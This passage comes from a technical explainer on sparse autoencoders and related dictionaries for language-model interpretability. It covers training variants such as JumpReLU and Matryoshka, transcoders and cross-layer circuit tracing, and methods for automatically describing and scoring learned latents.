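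JumpReLU needs no sorting and no auxiliary loss, so each training step takes less compute than with TopK or Gated, but researchers may need several runs to find the λ that gives the L0 they want. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a practitioner's post, describes the original method as very difficult to use. In its author's experience, L0 barely responded to λ for the first billion tokens, and a successful run took about 2 billion tokens. The post recommends Anthropic's training method, in which L0 responds to λ as it does with an L1 penalty. The open-source library SAELens includes this method.

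### Setting L0 and discouraging latents that are active too often

The method of training thresholds also works with other penalties. To reach a chosen L0, McDougall and colleagues replace the L0 penalty in *Gemma Scope 2* with

λ (2/L*)(n − L*)²,

where n is the number of active latents and L* is the target. The penalty raises the thresholds when too many latents are active and lowers them when too few are.

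Two dictionaries with the same L0 can spread activity across their latents very differently. A dictionary of 100 latents that are each active on 1% of tokens has an L0 of 1, and so does one with a single latent that is always active and 99 that never are. JumpReLU and TopK both tend to produce some latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. In the Gemma 2 9B experiments of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, these made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary's 131,000 latents, or at most about 80, and tended to be harder to interpret than the others.

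In a March 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues extended the L0 penalty with a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. If pᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent i is active, the penalty is proportional to the sum of pᵢ + pᵢ²/p₀ over all latents, where p₀ is a chosen frequency. With p₀ = 0.1, the penalty for a latent active on 1% of tokens is 1.1 times the plain L0 penalty, and for one active on half of all tokens it is six times. The added term removed most high-frequency latents and made reconstruction slightly worse. The frequency penalty in *Gemma Scope 2* is a variant of this one.

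It is unclear whether removing these latents is a good idea. Smith and colleagues suspect that the penalty may just split a frequent latent into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret. A workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that most of these latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions and are never active together. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points learned different latents that spanned the same subspace. This suggests that the latents reflect something real in the activations, even if the individual directions are arbitrary.

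### Matryoshka training

A sparsity limit can also distort what the latents represent. Suppose the model represents punctuation and commas with perpendicular unit vectors p and c, so the activation at a comma is p + c. The autoencoder can reconstruct this activation with two latents, one for each direction, or with a single comma latent that points along p + c. Using one latent is sparser, so training favors this solution, and the punctuation latent stays inactive at commas. This is an example of absorption, which a later section covers along with the related effect of splitting.

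Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, discourage this by changing the reconstruction loss. They put the latents in a fixed order and require several prefixes of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own:

L = ‖x − x̂(first m₁ latents)‖² + ‖x − x̂(first m₂ latents)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(all latents)‖².

The main dictionary has 65,536 latents, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The early latents contribute to every term in the loss, so they have to be widely useful, while later latents can specialise.

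In the comma example, suppose the first prefix includes the punctuation latent but not the comma latent. If the punctuation latent is active at the comma, the first prefix leaves an error of 1, because only c is missing. If it is inactive, the error is 2. Keeping it active therefore lowers the loss by 1 but adds one active latent. With an L0 penalty, this is worthwhile if λ is less than 1.

The group tested this on artificial data in which some features occur only when a more general parent feature is present. The parent's latent was inactive whenever a child feature was present in an ordinary autoencoder, but stayed active in the Matryoshka autoencoder. On Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 40, Matryoshka autoencoders explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK. Training took about 50% longer. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that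 Matryoshka training does not ensure that separate runs learn the same general latents.

### Fine-tuning on the model's output

In all of these designs, the reconstruction loss weights errors in every direction equally, although errors in some directions affect the model's predictions much more than others. End-to-end training also measures how the reconstruction changes the model's output. Dan Braun and colleagues introduced this method for sparse autoencoders in 2024, and Adam Karvonen's 2025 version uses it only in a short fine-tuning phase after ordinary training.

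McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their autoencoders this way. They run the model once normally and once with the reconstruction in place of the original activation, and compare the two probability distributions over the next token. The difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if they are identical. With MSE as the squared reconstruction error, the loss is

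(MSE + αβ KL) / (1 + β), where α = MSE / (KL + 10⁻⁸).

The factor α rescales the KL term to the size of the reconstruction error (MSE), so β sets their relative weight. With β = 0 the loss is the ordinary one, and with β = 1 the two terms count equally. The training program treats α as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise the KL term would almost cancel out, because α × KL nearly equals the MSE.

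End-to-end training takes more compute because gradients have to pass back through the later layers of the language model, which is one reason to restrict it to a short final phase. Keeping the reconstruction term discourages the autoencoder from producing the right output with activations unlike the model's normal ones.

### Designs with different assumptions about structure

All the designs so far process tokens separately and give each latent a single direction. Since 2025, researchers have begun to relax these assumptions.

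Temporal designs use token order. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that BatchTopK implicitly assumes that latents on different tokens are statistically independent, which fits text poorly because a topic can last for paragraphs. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a design that starts from BatchTopK values and learns a separate timescale for each latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues list other designs that encourage latents to change smoothly over time, and some that separate what the context predicts from what is new.

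Subspace designs can represent features that need more than one direction. For example, the day of the week could be represented as a position on a circle, which takes two dimensions. An ordinary autoencoder might cover the circle with many separate latents, while a subspace design can treat the circle's plane as one unit.

Matching-pursuit autoencoders choose active latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution from the activation before choosing the next. This helps when features overlap. In the first section's example with three directions in a plane, features 1 and 2 were both present with strength 1, but a single-step encoder returned 0.5 for each. Matching pursuit first gives latent 1 a value of 0.5 and subtracts its contribution. The remainder has a dot product of 0.75 with direction 2, so latent 2 gets 0.75. After two more steps, the values are 0.875 and about 0.94,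 and both approach 1 with further steps. The disadvantage is that the encoder must run these steps in sequence.

### Reconstruction at equal L0

Researchers usually compare designs at the same L0 and width, since using more latents makes reconstruction easier. They measure squared error and delta loss, which is how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

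ReLU with an L1 penalty performs worst in these comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that TopK had a lower error than ReLU on GPT-2 small, and that the gap grew with dictionary width. TopK and Gated had similar errors, but TopK had the lower delta loss.

The differences among the newer designs are smaller. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU had a lower delta loss than Gated and matched or slightly beat TopK. Human raters judged latents from the three designs similarly interpretable. In the BatchTopK paper, Bussmann and colleagues found BatchTopK did better than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. On GPT-2 small, it also had a lower squared error and delta loss than JumpReLU. On Gemma 2 2B, its squared error was lower than JumpReLU's, but its delta loss was lower only at the sparsest setting, k = 16.

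Differences in training may explain some of this disagreement. The BatchTopK comparison trained each autoencoder on 1 billion tokens, fewer than the roughly 2 billion that the SAELens user found necessary for JumpReLU. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used 8 billion and checked that all their autoencoders had converged.

More elaborate activation functions seem to add little. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports that replacing JumpReLU with a more flexible learned function on Gemma 2 2B reduced squared error by less than 1.5% at every width tested, for L0 values between about 20 and 80.

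Even at equal L0, a lower error does not guarantee better latents. In an extreme example from Gao and colleagues, an infinitely wide dictionary with one latent for every possible activation would reconstruct everything perfectly but reveal nothing about structure. The Matryoshka results also support this, since that design trades some reconstruction accuracy for more general latents. Smith and colleagues recommend spending much less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on the limitations that make autoencoders less useful in practice.

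Open releases still use different designs. The first *Gemma Scope* used JumpReLU alone, and *Gemma Scope 2* combines it with Matryoshka training. *Qwen-Scope* uses TopK, as did *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B. According to the SAELens user's post, most people who train their own autoencoders avoid JumpReLU because BatchTopK is much easier to train.

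## Can the same method describe computations that span several layers?

An ordinary autoencoder describes a model's activations at one point in the network. If one latent is active at layer 5 and another at layer 10, the two autoencoders don't show whether the first latent helped activate the second. To study this, researchers have either kept ordinary autoencoders and measured how latents affect one another, or changed the training target so that the dictionary approximates a step of the model's computation.

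### Circuits built from ordinary autoencoders

A circuit is the part of a model's computation that produces a particular behaviour. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) builds circuits from the latents of autoencoders trained on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer of Pythia-70M. It studies how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does", not "do".

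Autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, so a circuit made only of latents would leave out part of the computation. Marks and colleagues therefore write each activation x as its reconstruction plus an error, x = x̂ + ε, and include ε as a node in the circuit alongside the latents. This leaves the model's computation exactly as it was, and the circuit can be used to measure how much of the behaviour depends on the errors.

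To find the nodes that matter, they compare two inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let m be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's effect is the change in m when the node takes its value from the second input while the model processes the first. Running the model separately for every node would take too long, so they estimate the effect from a gradient:

effect ≈ ∇ₐm · (a₂ − a₁),

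where a₁ and a₂ are the node's values on the two inputs. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all nodes together. The estimate is poor in early layers, so their experiments use a slower version that takes the gradient at ten points between a₁ and a₂. They keep the nodes with large effects and select the connections between them in a similar way.

Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on the task, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison favours the latents because their circuits also include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Removing the error nodes of the residual stream severely damaged performance. The circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted in detail had 86 nodes and recovered only 21% of the performance lost when every node is set to its average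 value. Neurons have done better in some later work, discussed below.

### Transcoders

These circuits describe effects on particular inputs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates another latent after an MLP. Measuring this on one input doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the second latent, or whether Polish surnames always do, because the effect passes through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

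Their solution is to replace the MLP with a transcoder, a sparse dictionary trained to produce the MLP's output from its input. If x is the input to the MLP, the transcoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec,

and training minimises

L = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The essential change from an autoencoder is the target. Write dᵢ for the decoder direction of latent i, and eⱼ for the encoder weights of a latent j in a later layer. Ignoring attention and normalisation for now, latent i contributes directly to the pre-activation of latent j by

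zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ).

The dot product depends only on the transcoder weights, so it is the same for every input. If it is 0.4, latent i contributes 1.2 on a token where its value is 3, and 0.2 where its value is 0.5. Researchers can also take the dot product of eⱼ with the embedding of each token in the vocabulary. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggested Polish surnames before anyone had looked at example text.

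Transcoder latents seem about as interpretable as autoencoder latents. In a blind comparison of 50 random latents from each at one layer of Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern for 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the autoencoder latents.

Some of what an MLP does is close to linear, such as carrying a direction through unchanged or rotating it. A transcoder represents this inefficiently, because for any given set of 32 active latents its output depends on only 32 directions of the input. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear term:

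ŷ = W_dec z + W_skip x + b_dec.

With 32 active latents on Gemma 2 2B, inserting skip transcoders raised the model's prediction loss by 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for autoencoders on the MLP output. The skip transcoder's latents also had higher automated interpretability scores. On Pythia-160M, the loss rose by 1.23% with plain transcoders, 1.10% with autoencoders and 0.73% with skip transcoders, which shows that the linear term matters. McDougall and colleagues also found that skip connections reduced the fraction of variance unexplained at a given L0 on Gemma 3. However, W_skip is a dense matrix without labelled parts, so some of the computation moves out of the interpretable dictionary. Paulo and colleagues left analysis of the matrix to future work.

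### Features spread over several layers

Separate dictionaries for each layer can contain many copies of the same latent, because a feature often stays in the residual stream for many layers. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which two features combine into a third. Per-layer autoencoders would need 13 latents, while a dictionary shared across layers would need three. Several layers may also each compute part of a feature, so no single layer contains all of it.

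Their crosscoder is a shared dictionary of this kind. If x¹ to xᴸ are a token's activations at L layers, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc¹x¹ + … + W_encᴸxᴸ + b_enc)

x̂ˡ = W_decˡ z + b_decˡ for each layer l.

The crosscoder's loss is the sum of the squared errors at all layers plus an L1 penalty, which multiplies each latent's value by the summed lengths of its decoder directions. A latent has one value per token but a different decoder direction at each layer, so it can follow a feature whose direction changes across layers. Such changes were common in an 18-layer model. On that model, the crosscoder reached a lower loss than per-layer autoencoders with the same total number of latents, but at large budgets it needed about twice as much compute as they did to reach a given loss.

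This basic crosscoder can use late layers to reconstruct early ones, which makes it unsuitable for tracing the order of a computation. In a weakly causal crosscoder, each latent takes its input from one layer and reconstructs only that layer and later ones.

A cross-layer transcoder combines this restriction with the transcoder's target. Each latent takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer l is

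ŷˡ = W_dec¹→ˡ z¹ + W_dec²→ˡ z² + … + W_decˡ→ˡ zˡ,

where z¹ holds the values of the latents at layer 1, and so on. The loss is the sum of the squared errors at all layers plus a sparsity penalty.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained such dictionaries at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing*. One example is the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark". Per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next, while the cross-layer transcoder needed only Copenhagen latents at layer 1. The cross-layer version is easier to follow but may hide what the model does. The per-layer version also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer version did not show.

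### Tracing a circuit step by step

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first identifies the state as Texas.

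1. **Replace the MLPs.** The researchers substitute the transcoder for the MLPs and add an error node at each layer and token to make up the difference. The output on this prompt then matches the original exactly. Without this correction, the largest dictionary for Anthropic's 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of a set of test prompts.

2. **Freeze attention.** An attention pattern specifies how much information each token takes from each earlier token. The researchers hold these patterns at their values for the prompt, along with the factors that normalise activations. Attention then becomes a fixed linear operation, so the effect of one latent on the pre-activation of another is linear too.

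3. **Compute the contributions.** The contribution of latent s to latent t is its value times a weight, w, which sums the linear routes between them through the residual stream and attention heads. All contributions to a latent add up to its pre-activation. The resulting attribution graph connects the input tokens, active latents, error nodes and possible output tokens.

4. **Prune the graph.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To find the important nodes, the researchers take absolute values, rescale the contributions to each node so that they sum to 1, and multiply along each path. Suppose an output gets 60% of its input from a latent and 40% from an error node, and the latent gets 75% of its input from a token. The token's influence on the output through that latent is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%. By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence,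 which typically leaves a tenth of them.

5. **Group and interpret the latents.** The researchers group related latents by hand. In the Dallas graph, Dallas latents activated Texas latents, and latents for the word "capital" activated latents that promote the names of capitals. Both groups then activated latents that promote "Austin". A shortcut that bypassed the intermediate step also contributed.

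6. **Intervene in the original model.** Suppressing the Dallas latents reduced the activity of the Texas latents but barely affected those that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. The researchers then suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

The last result is good evidence that a representation of the state affects the answer. The changes in other latents are weaker evidence, because the intervention method holds earlier activations fixed and so guarantees some of the predicted effects. Lindsey and colleagues chose their published examples from the cases that succeeded, and they estimate that they got satisfying insight from the graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

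In broader tests, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one latent's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model. When they made the same changes in the original model and its replacement, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

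### The benefits and costs of spanning layers

McDougall and colleagues compared transcoder designs on Gemma 3 1B by tracing the prompt "The National Data Authority (N". Cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latent nodes than single-layer ones to account for the same share of influence, and adding skip connections to either type reduced the number further. They plot results for only this prompt but say that their results generally agree with Anthropic's.

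The size of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage over per-layer transcoders depends on the measure. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from input tokens through latents, without passing through error nodes. For one example prompt, *Circuit Tracing* reports a replacement score of 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents. The completeness score, which gives partial credit when a node's inputs are only partly explained, was 0.80 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 for the per-layer transcoders.

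Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train because each layer needs a separate decoder matrix for itself and every later layer. With L layers, that makes L(L + 1)/2 decoder matrices instead of L. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained for Qwen3-8B, with 32,768 latents at each of 36 layers. It has 666 decoder matrices and 36 encoder matrices of about 134 million numbers each, or 94 billion parameters. Single-layer transcoders of the same width would have under 10 billion. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training 5 million latents on Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU. But they found cross-layer transcoders at least as good as per-layer ones for the same training compute, because the cross-layer ones need fewer latents.

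McDougall and colleagues skipped multiplications by inactive latents, as Gao and colleagues did, so compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. When they built multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones, they also left out later latents that closely matched an earlier one already chosen. Zhuo and colleagues fixed the number of active latents per token, which made inactive ones easier to skip and each training step 2.9 times faster.

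### What the graph leaves out

Frozen attention patterns show what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. They found that this omission made the graph essentially useless for many prompts.

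Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by decomposing attention scores, the numbers from which an attention head computes its pattern. A score depends on the activation at the token receiving information, called the query, and at the token supplying it, called the key. If latent i is active at the query and latent j at the key, the pair contributes

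zᵢ zⱼ (dᵢᵀ W_QK dⱼ),

where W_QK is a fixed matrix for that head. Biases and reconstruction errors supply the rest of the score. In the Sally example, the relevant heads matched latents at the second "Aunt" with latents at "Sally" for the name of an aunt or uncle. Suppressing the name latents in these heads' scores made the model predict generic aunt names instead.

A head's pattern depends on competition among tokens, and with this method researchers still have to look for important competing scores by hand. Kamath and colleagues used autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer because tracing every sequence of attention heads between distant transcoder latents is impractical. This makes connections through MLPs nonlinear again, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve. Open circuit-tracing software now includes attention, according to an April 2026 post listed on Neuronpedia's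 *The Residual Stream*.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes another approach, which is to train the model further so that its attention becomes sparse. Across ten graphs, the retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution. These graphs describe the retrained model, which may compute its answers differently from the original.

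Error nodes are a separate problem because they influence other nodes but have no traceable inputs. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware that was written with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the cause of the refusal. Graphs also omit inactive latents by default, even though a model's answer may depend on one latent having suppressed another.

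Better dictionaries reduce the errors, but slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found the middle layers of Qwen3-8B hardest to reconstruct, with more than 40% of the variance unexplained in layers 15 to 19 when every layer had the same number of active latents. They instead fixed the total number of active latents at 360 per token and kept those with the largest values, regardless of layer. This moved active latents from the last layers to the middle ones, where the unexplained variance fell by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. The average unexplained variance over all layers fell from 27.6% to 27.1%.

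## How does one find out what a learned feature means?

Training gives each latent a direction and a rule for when it is active, but no description. To find out what a latent stands for, researchers look at the text that activates it and at how it changes the model's output. A person can do this for a few hundred latents. Dictionaries often have tens of thousands or more, so language models now write most of the descriptions, and other language models test them.

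### Inspecting a latent by hand

Researchers usually start by running a lot of text through the model and listing the passages on which the latent is most active. If the strongest activation always falls on the word "forever", their first guess is that the latent responds to that word.

The top passages can mislead, because they may share something that the other passages lack. In an example from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote two descriptions of the same latent. The first, based on the latent's top passages, said that it responds to buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. The second, based on passages sampled across the whole range of activation, added that it also responds to "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". A second language model then used each description to predict which other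 passages activate the latent. Its predictions were right 74% of the time with the first description and 93% with the second.

Sampling widely can also hide a pattern. For another latent, a description based on the top passages was about food and leftovers, and it gave 89% accuracy. A description based on passages from the whole range was vague, mentioning prepositions and articles, and it gave 54%, barely better than guessing. On average, though, descriptions based only on top passages scored lower than those based on wider samples, mainly because they missed text that activates the latent weakly.

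To see what a latent does, researchers can look at the output tokens it promotes. A model computes its score for each possible next token by multiplying the final activation by a matrix W_U, called the unembedding matrix. Applying the same step to the latent's decoder direction d gives

w = W_U LayerNorm(d),

where LayerNorm is the model's final normalisation step. The tokens with the highest values in w are those the latent promotes most directly, and those with the lowest values are those it suppresses. This takes a single matrix multiplication and no text. However, it ignores everything that later layers do with the direction, and Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, found it less informative in early layers.

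A more direct test is to hold the latent at a high value while the model continues a neutral opening such as "I think", and then read what the model writes. The right value is hard to choose, since a low one may have no visible effect and a high one can reduce the text to nonsense. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore tried several strengths for each latent, chosen by how far they shifted the model's next-token probabilities.

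### Simulation

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the interpretation of neurons. GPT-4 described each GPT-2 neuron from text that activates it. It then simulated the neuron by using the description to predict the neuron's activation at every token. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, as in the later study by Cunningham and colleagues.

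Suppose a latent's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2. If the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0, the correlation is 0.97. If it predicts the same peak one token too early, as 0, 10, 0 and 0, the correlation is −0.44. A description that correctly identifies the kind of passage can therefore still score poorly if the simulator misses the exact token.

Simulation also takes a lot of compute, because it requires a prediction for every token. Researchers usually test only a few passages per latent, a mix of top-activating and random ones. Paulo and colleagues argue that predicting exact values is mostly unnecessary. A latent is inactive on nearly all tokens, so most of its variation comes from whether it is active at all. They therefore treat a description as a classifier that should separate activating from non-activating text.

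### Detection and fuzzing

One method records the activations of a dictionary's latents on 10 million tokens of text. For each latent, Llama 3.1 70B receives 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and writes a description. A language model acting as a judge then uses the description to classify new passages. In **detection**, the judge decides whether each passage activates the latent. In **fuzzing**, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether those tokens activate the latent.

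*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined a latent at layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B that responds to locks in program code, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once, but not to sentences such as "He turned the lock on the door." The table uses invented snippets and answers to show how detection might go if a language model had described this latent as "locks and locking".

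| Snippet | Latent active? | Judge's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lock = threading.Lock()` | Yes | Yes | Right |
| `with self.rlock:` | Yes | Yes | Right |
| `m.lock(); total += 1;` | Yes | Yes | Right |
| `lock.release()` | Yes | Yes | Right |
| `public synchronized void add()` | Yes | No | Wrong |
| `for i in range(10):` | No | No | Right |
| The soup needs more salt. | No | No | Right |
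| Shares fell 3% on Tuesday. | No | No | Right |
| She plays the violin. | No | No | Right |
| Rain is likely in the north. | No | No | Right |

The judge gets nine out of ten right, so the score is 0.9. But the description is too broad, and none of the five inactive snippets reveals this. If we replace them with five sentences about door locks, the judge will wrongly answer "yes" to all of them, and the score will fall to 0.4. Such examples, called hard negatives, are rare in random text, because most latents are active on less than 0.1% of the data and a random passage is unlikely to mention anything related. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding hard negatives in text that activates latents with similar decoder directions, but their main results use random negatives.

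In fuzzing, the first snippet might come with `Lock` marked, which would be right, or with the equals sign marked, which would be wrong.

Scores also depend on how researchers compute them. The example uses accuracy, but *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the judge rates a random activating passage above a random non-activating one. According to that paper, choices in the pipeline account for most of the variance in scores, so numbers from different studies may not be comparable.

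The next table gives the costs that Paulo and colleagues estimated with Llama 70B as the judge, using 100 passages per latent. It also shows how the scores correlated with simulation scores over 800 descriptions and with human ratings over 81. Embedding similarity, which is cheaper still, turns the description and the passages into vectors and compares them.

| Score | Cost per 100,000 latents | Rank correlation with simulation | Rank correlation with human ratings |
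|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | – | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding similarity | $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Simulation has the lower cost only with access to the judge's token probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their best models. Fuzzing is the closest substitute because it also tests whether the description picks out the right tokens. Its scores agreed with human judgments slightly better than simulation's did.

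Disagreement between the scores can show what is wrong with a description. One description, "verbs that connect a subject to further details, mostly in formal or descriptive writing", scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the judge could recognise a marked "is" as the right kind of word. It scored only 0.43 on detection because almost any passage contains such a verb. Another description, for a latent active on web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the judge had to work out which parts of the address activate the latent.

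### What triggers a latent and what it does

All these scores test whether a description predicts when a latent is active, not whether it predicts what the latent does to the output. A latent's effect can differ from what activates it because the direction it detects need not match the direction it adds, and later layers determine how that addition affects the output.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a latent that is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance, but switching it on makes the model write about war. These findings suggest that the latent promotes the idea of war in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who labelled it "business competition" from the activating text alone would get the wrong result if they used it to make the model write about business.

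To describe effects, they give a language model the tokens that a latent promotes or suppresses, instead of passages that activate it. They find these tokens either with the matrix multiplication above or by switching the latent on and recording which token scores change most. They then compare the resulting descriptions with ordinary ones in two tests:

- **Input test.** A language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the latent more on average.
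- **Output test.** The researchers generate text with the latent switched on, and more text with each of two random latents switched on. A judge must match the description to the right set of texts, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Across thousands of latents in Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 small, ordinary descriptions did better on the input test and output-centred ones on the output test, often by wide margins. Using both kinds of evidence gave the best results on both tests. The input test is lenient, since a description passes however small the difference in activation, and the paper describes the output test as fairly noisy.

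They also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 latents whose descriptions had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 latents. For 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the output-centred description was a more general version of the other. For the remaining 13, the two descriptions had no clear relation.

Output tokens can also help when there is no activating text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma 2 latents that appeared dead in public data and built prompts from the tokens each one promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the residual stream latents, but only 9% of the MLP latents. Most successful prompts consisted of a start-of-text marker and a single token. Many apparently dead latents may therefore respond to text that is missing from the sample.

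### Explainers that test or read latents

In the methods so far, the language model writes a description but gets no feedback on whether it is right. *SAGE*, by Han and colleagues, feeds test results back to the model. GPT-5 reads ten top-activating passages and proposes four hypotheses. For each one, it writes a test sentence, runs it through the model under study, and checks the latent's activation. It then accepts, rejects, or refines the hypothesis, or tries another test. If several hypotheses survive, the final description includes them all, which suits polysemantic latents.

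One Qwen3-4B latent had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'" on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels for open dictionaries. The agent found that neither "won't" nor "don't" activated the latent, and concluded that the latent responds to "can't".

Han and colleagues measured generative accuracy, which is how often sentences written from a latent's description activate that latent to at least half of its highest recorded value. At layer 23 of the open model GPT-OSS-20b, generative accuracy was 0.12 with Neuronpedia's method and 0.67 with *SAGE*, with GPT-5 writing the descriptions in both cases. At layer 11 of Qwen3-4B, the gain was smaller, from 0.12 to 0.23. The correlation between predicted and actual activations improved less, ranging from 0.52 to 0.70 with Neuronpedia's method and from 0.65 to 0.83 with *SAGE*. Each figure comes from only ten latents, so the results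 for single layers are uncertain.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, train an explainer model to write better descriptions in one attempt. They start with the chat version of the model under study and add the latent's decoder direction to the explainer's activations at a placeholder in the prompt. They first train the explainer to reproduce labels from Neuronpedia. The explainer then writes several candidate descriptions for each new latent, and another language model writes texts that fit each candidate. The candidate whose texts activate the latent most becomes the preferred answer, and a plausible candidate that does worse becomes the rejected one. Two rounds of training on such pairs make the explainer more likely to write descriptions like the preferred ones.

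At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia's default labels, which come from the small model GPT-4o mini, had a generative accuracy of 21%. The figure was 39% for labels by GPT-5, 40% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 46% for *SAEExplainer*. Most of *SAEExplainer*'s improvement over the default labels could therefore have come from using a stronger model.

Generative accuracy also favours both new methods, because they use much the same test to improve their descriptions. The output test from Gur-Arieh and colleagues is more independent. *SAEExplainer* did best on that test at five of the six layers that He and colleagues tried. It scored 71% at the Gemma 2 9B layer mentioned above, compared with 63% for the best Neuronpedia labels.

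In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) also add the decoder direction to a model's activations, but train only on existing labels. The trained model can describe a new latent without any activating text, which avoids running a large corpus through the model for every new dictionary. They trained versions for the Gemma 3 models on up to 48,000 quality-filtered labels. For latents it had not seen, the best version agreed with the existing label 52% of the time, compared with 1.6% before training. Agreement was 64% for a second dictionary at the same layer, on which the model had not trained. Agreement was much lower for smaller models and later layers.

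The model can also combine directions. When Meng and colleagues added a direction for love and enthusiasm together with one for coffee, the model wrote "love of coffee".

Agreement with existing labels is an imperfect measure of accuracy. The judge accepts a broader or narrower concept as a match. The test also includes only latents with clear patterns, so the model would probably do worse on a random sample. But when the labels disagree, the model's may sometimes be better. For a latent whose strongest activation was always on "forever", the existing label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the model's was "forever".

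### One label for many latents

A description can be accurate and still fail to identify a latent, because it may fit others equally well. McCann (2026) calls this descriptive collision in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*. McCann analysed 722 latents from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B that people had labelled for *Sparse Feature Circuits*. These latents had only 235 different labels, and 82% of them shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" was used for 101 latents.

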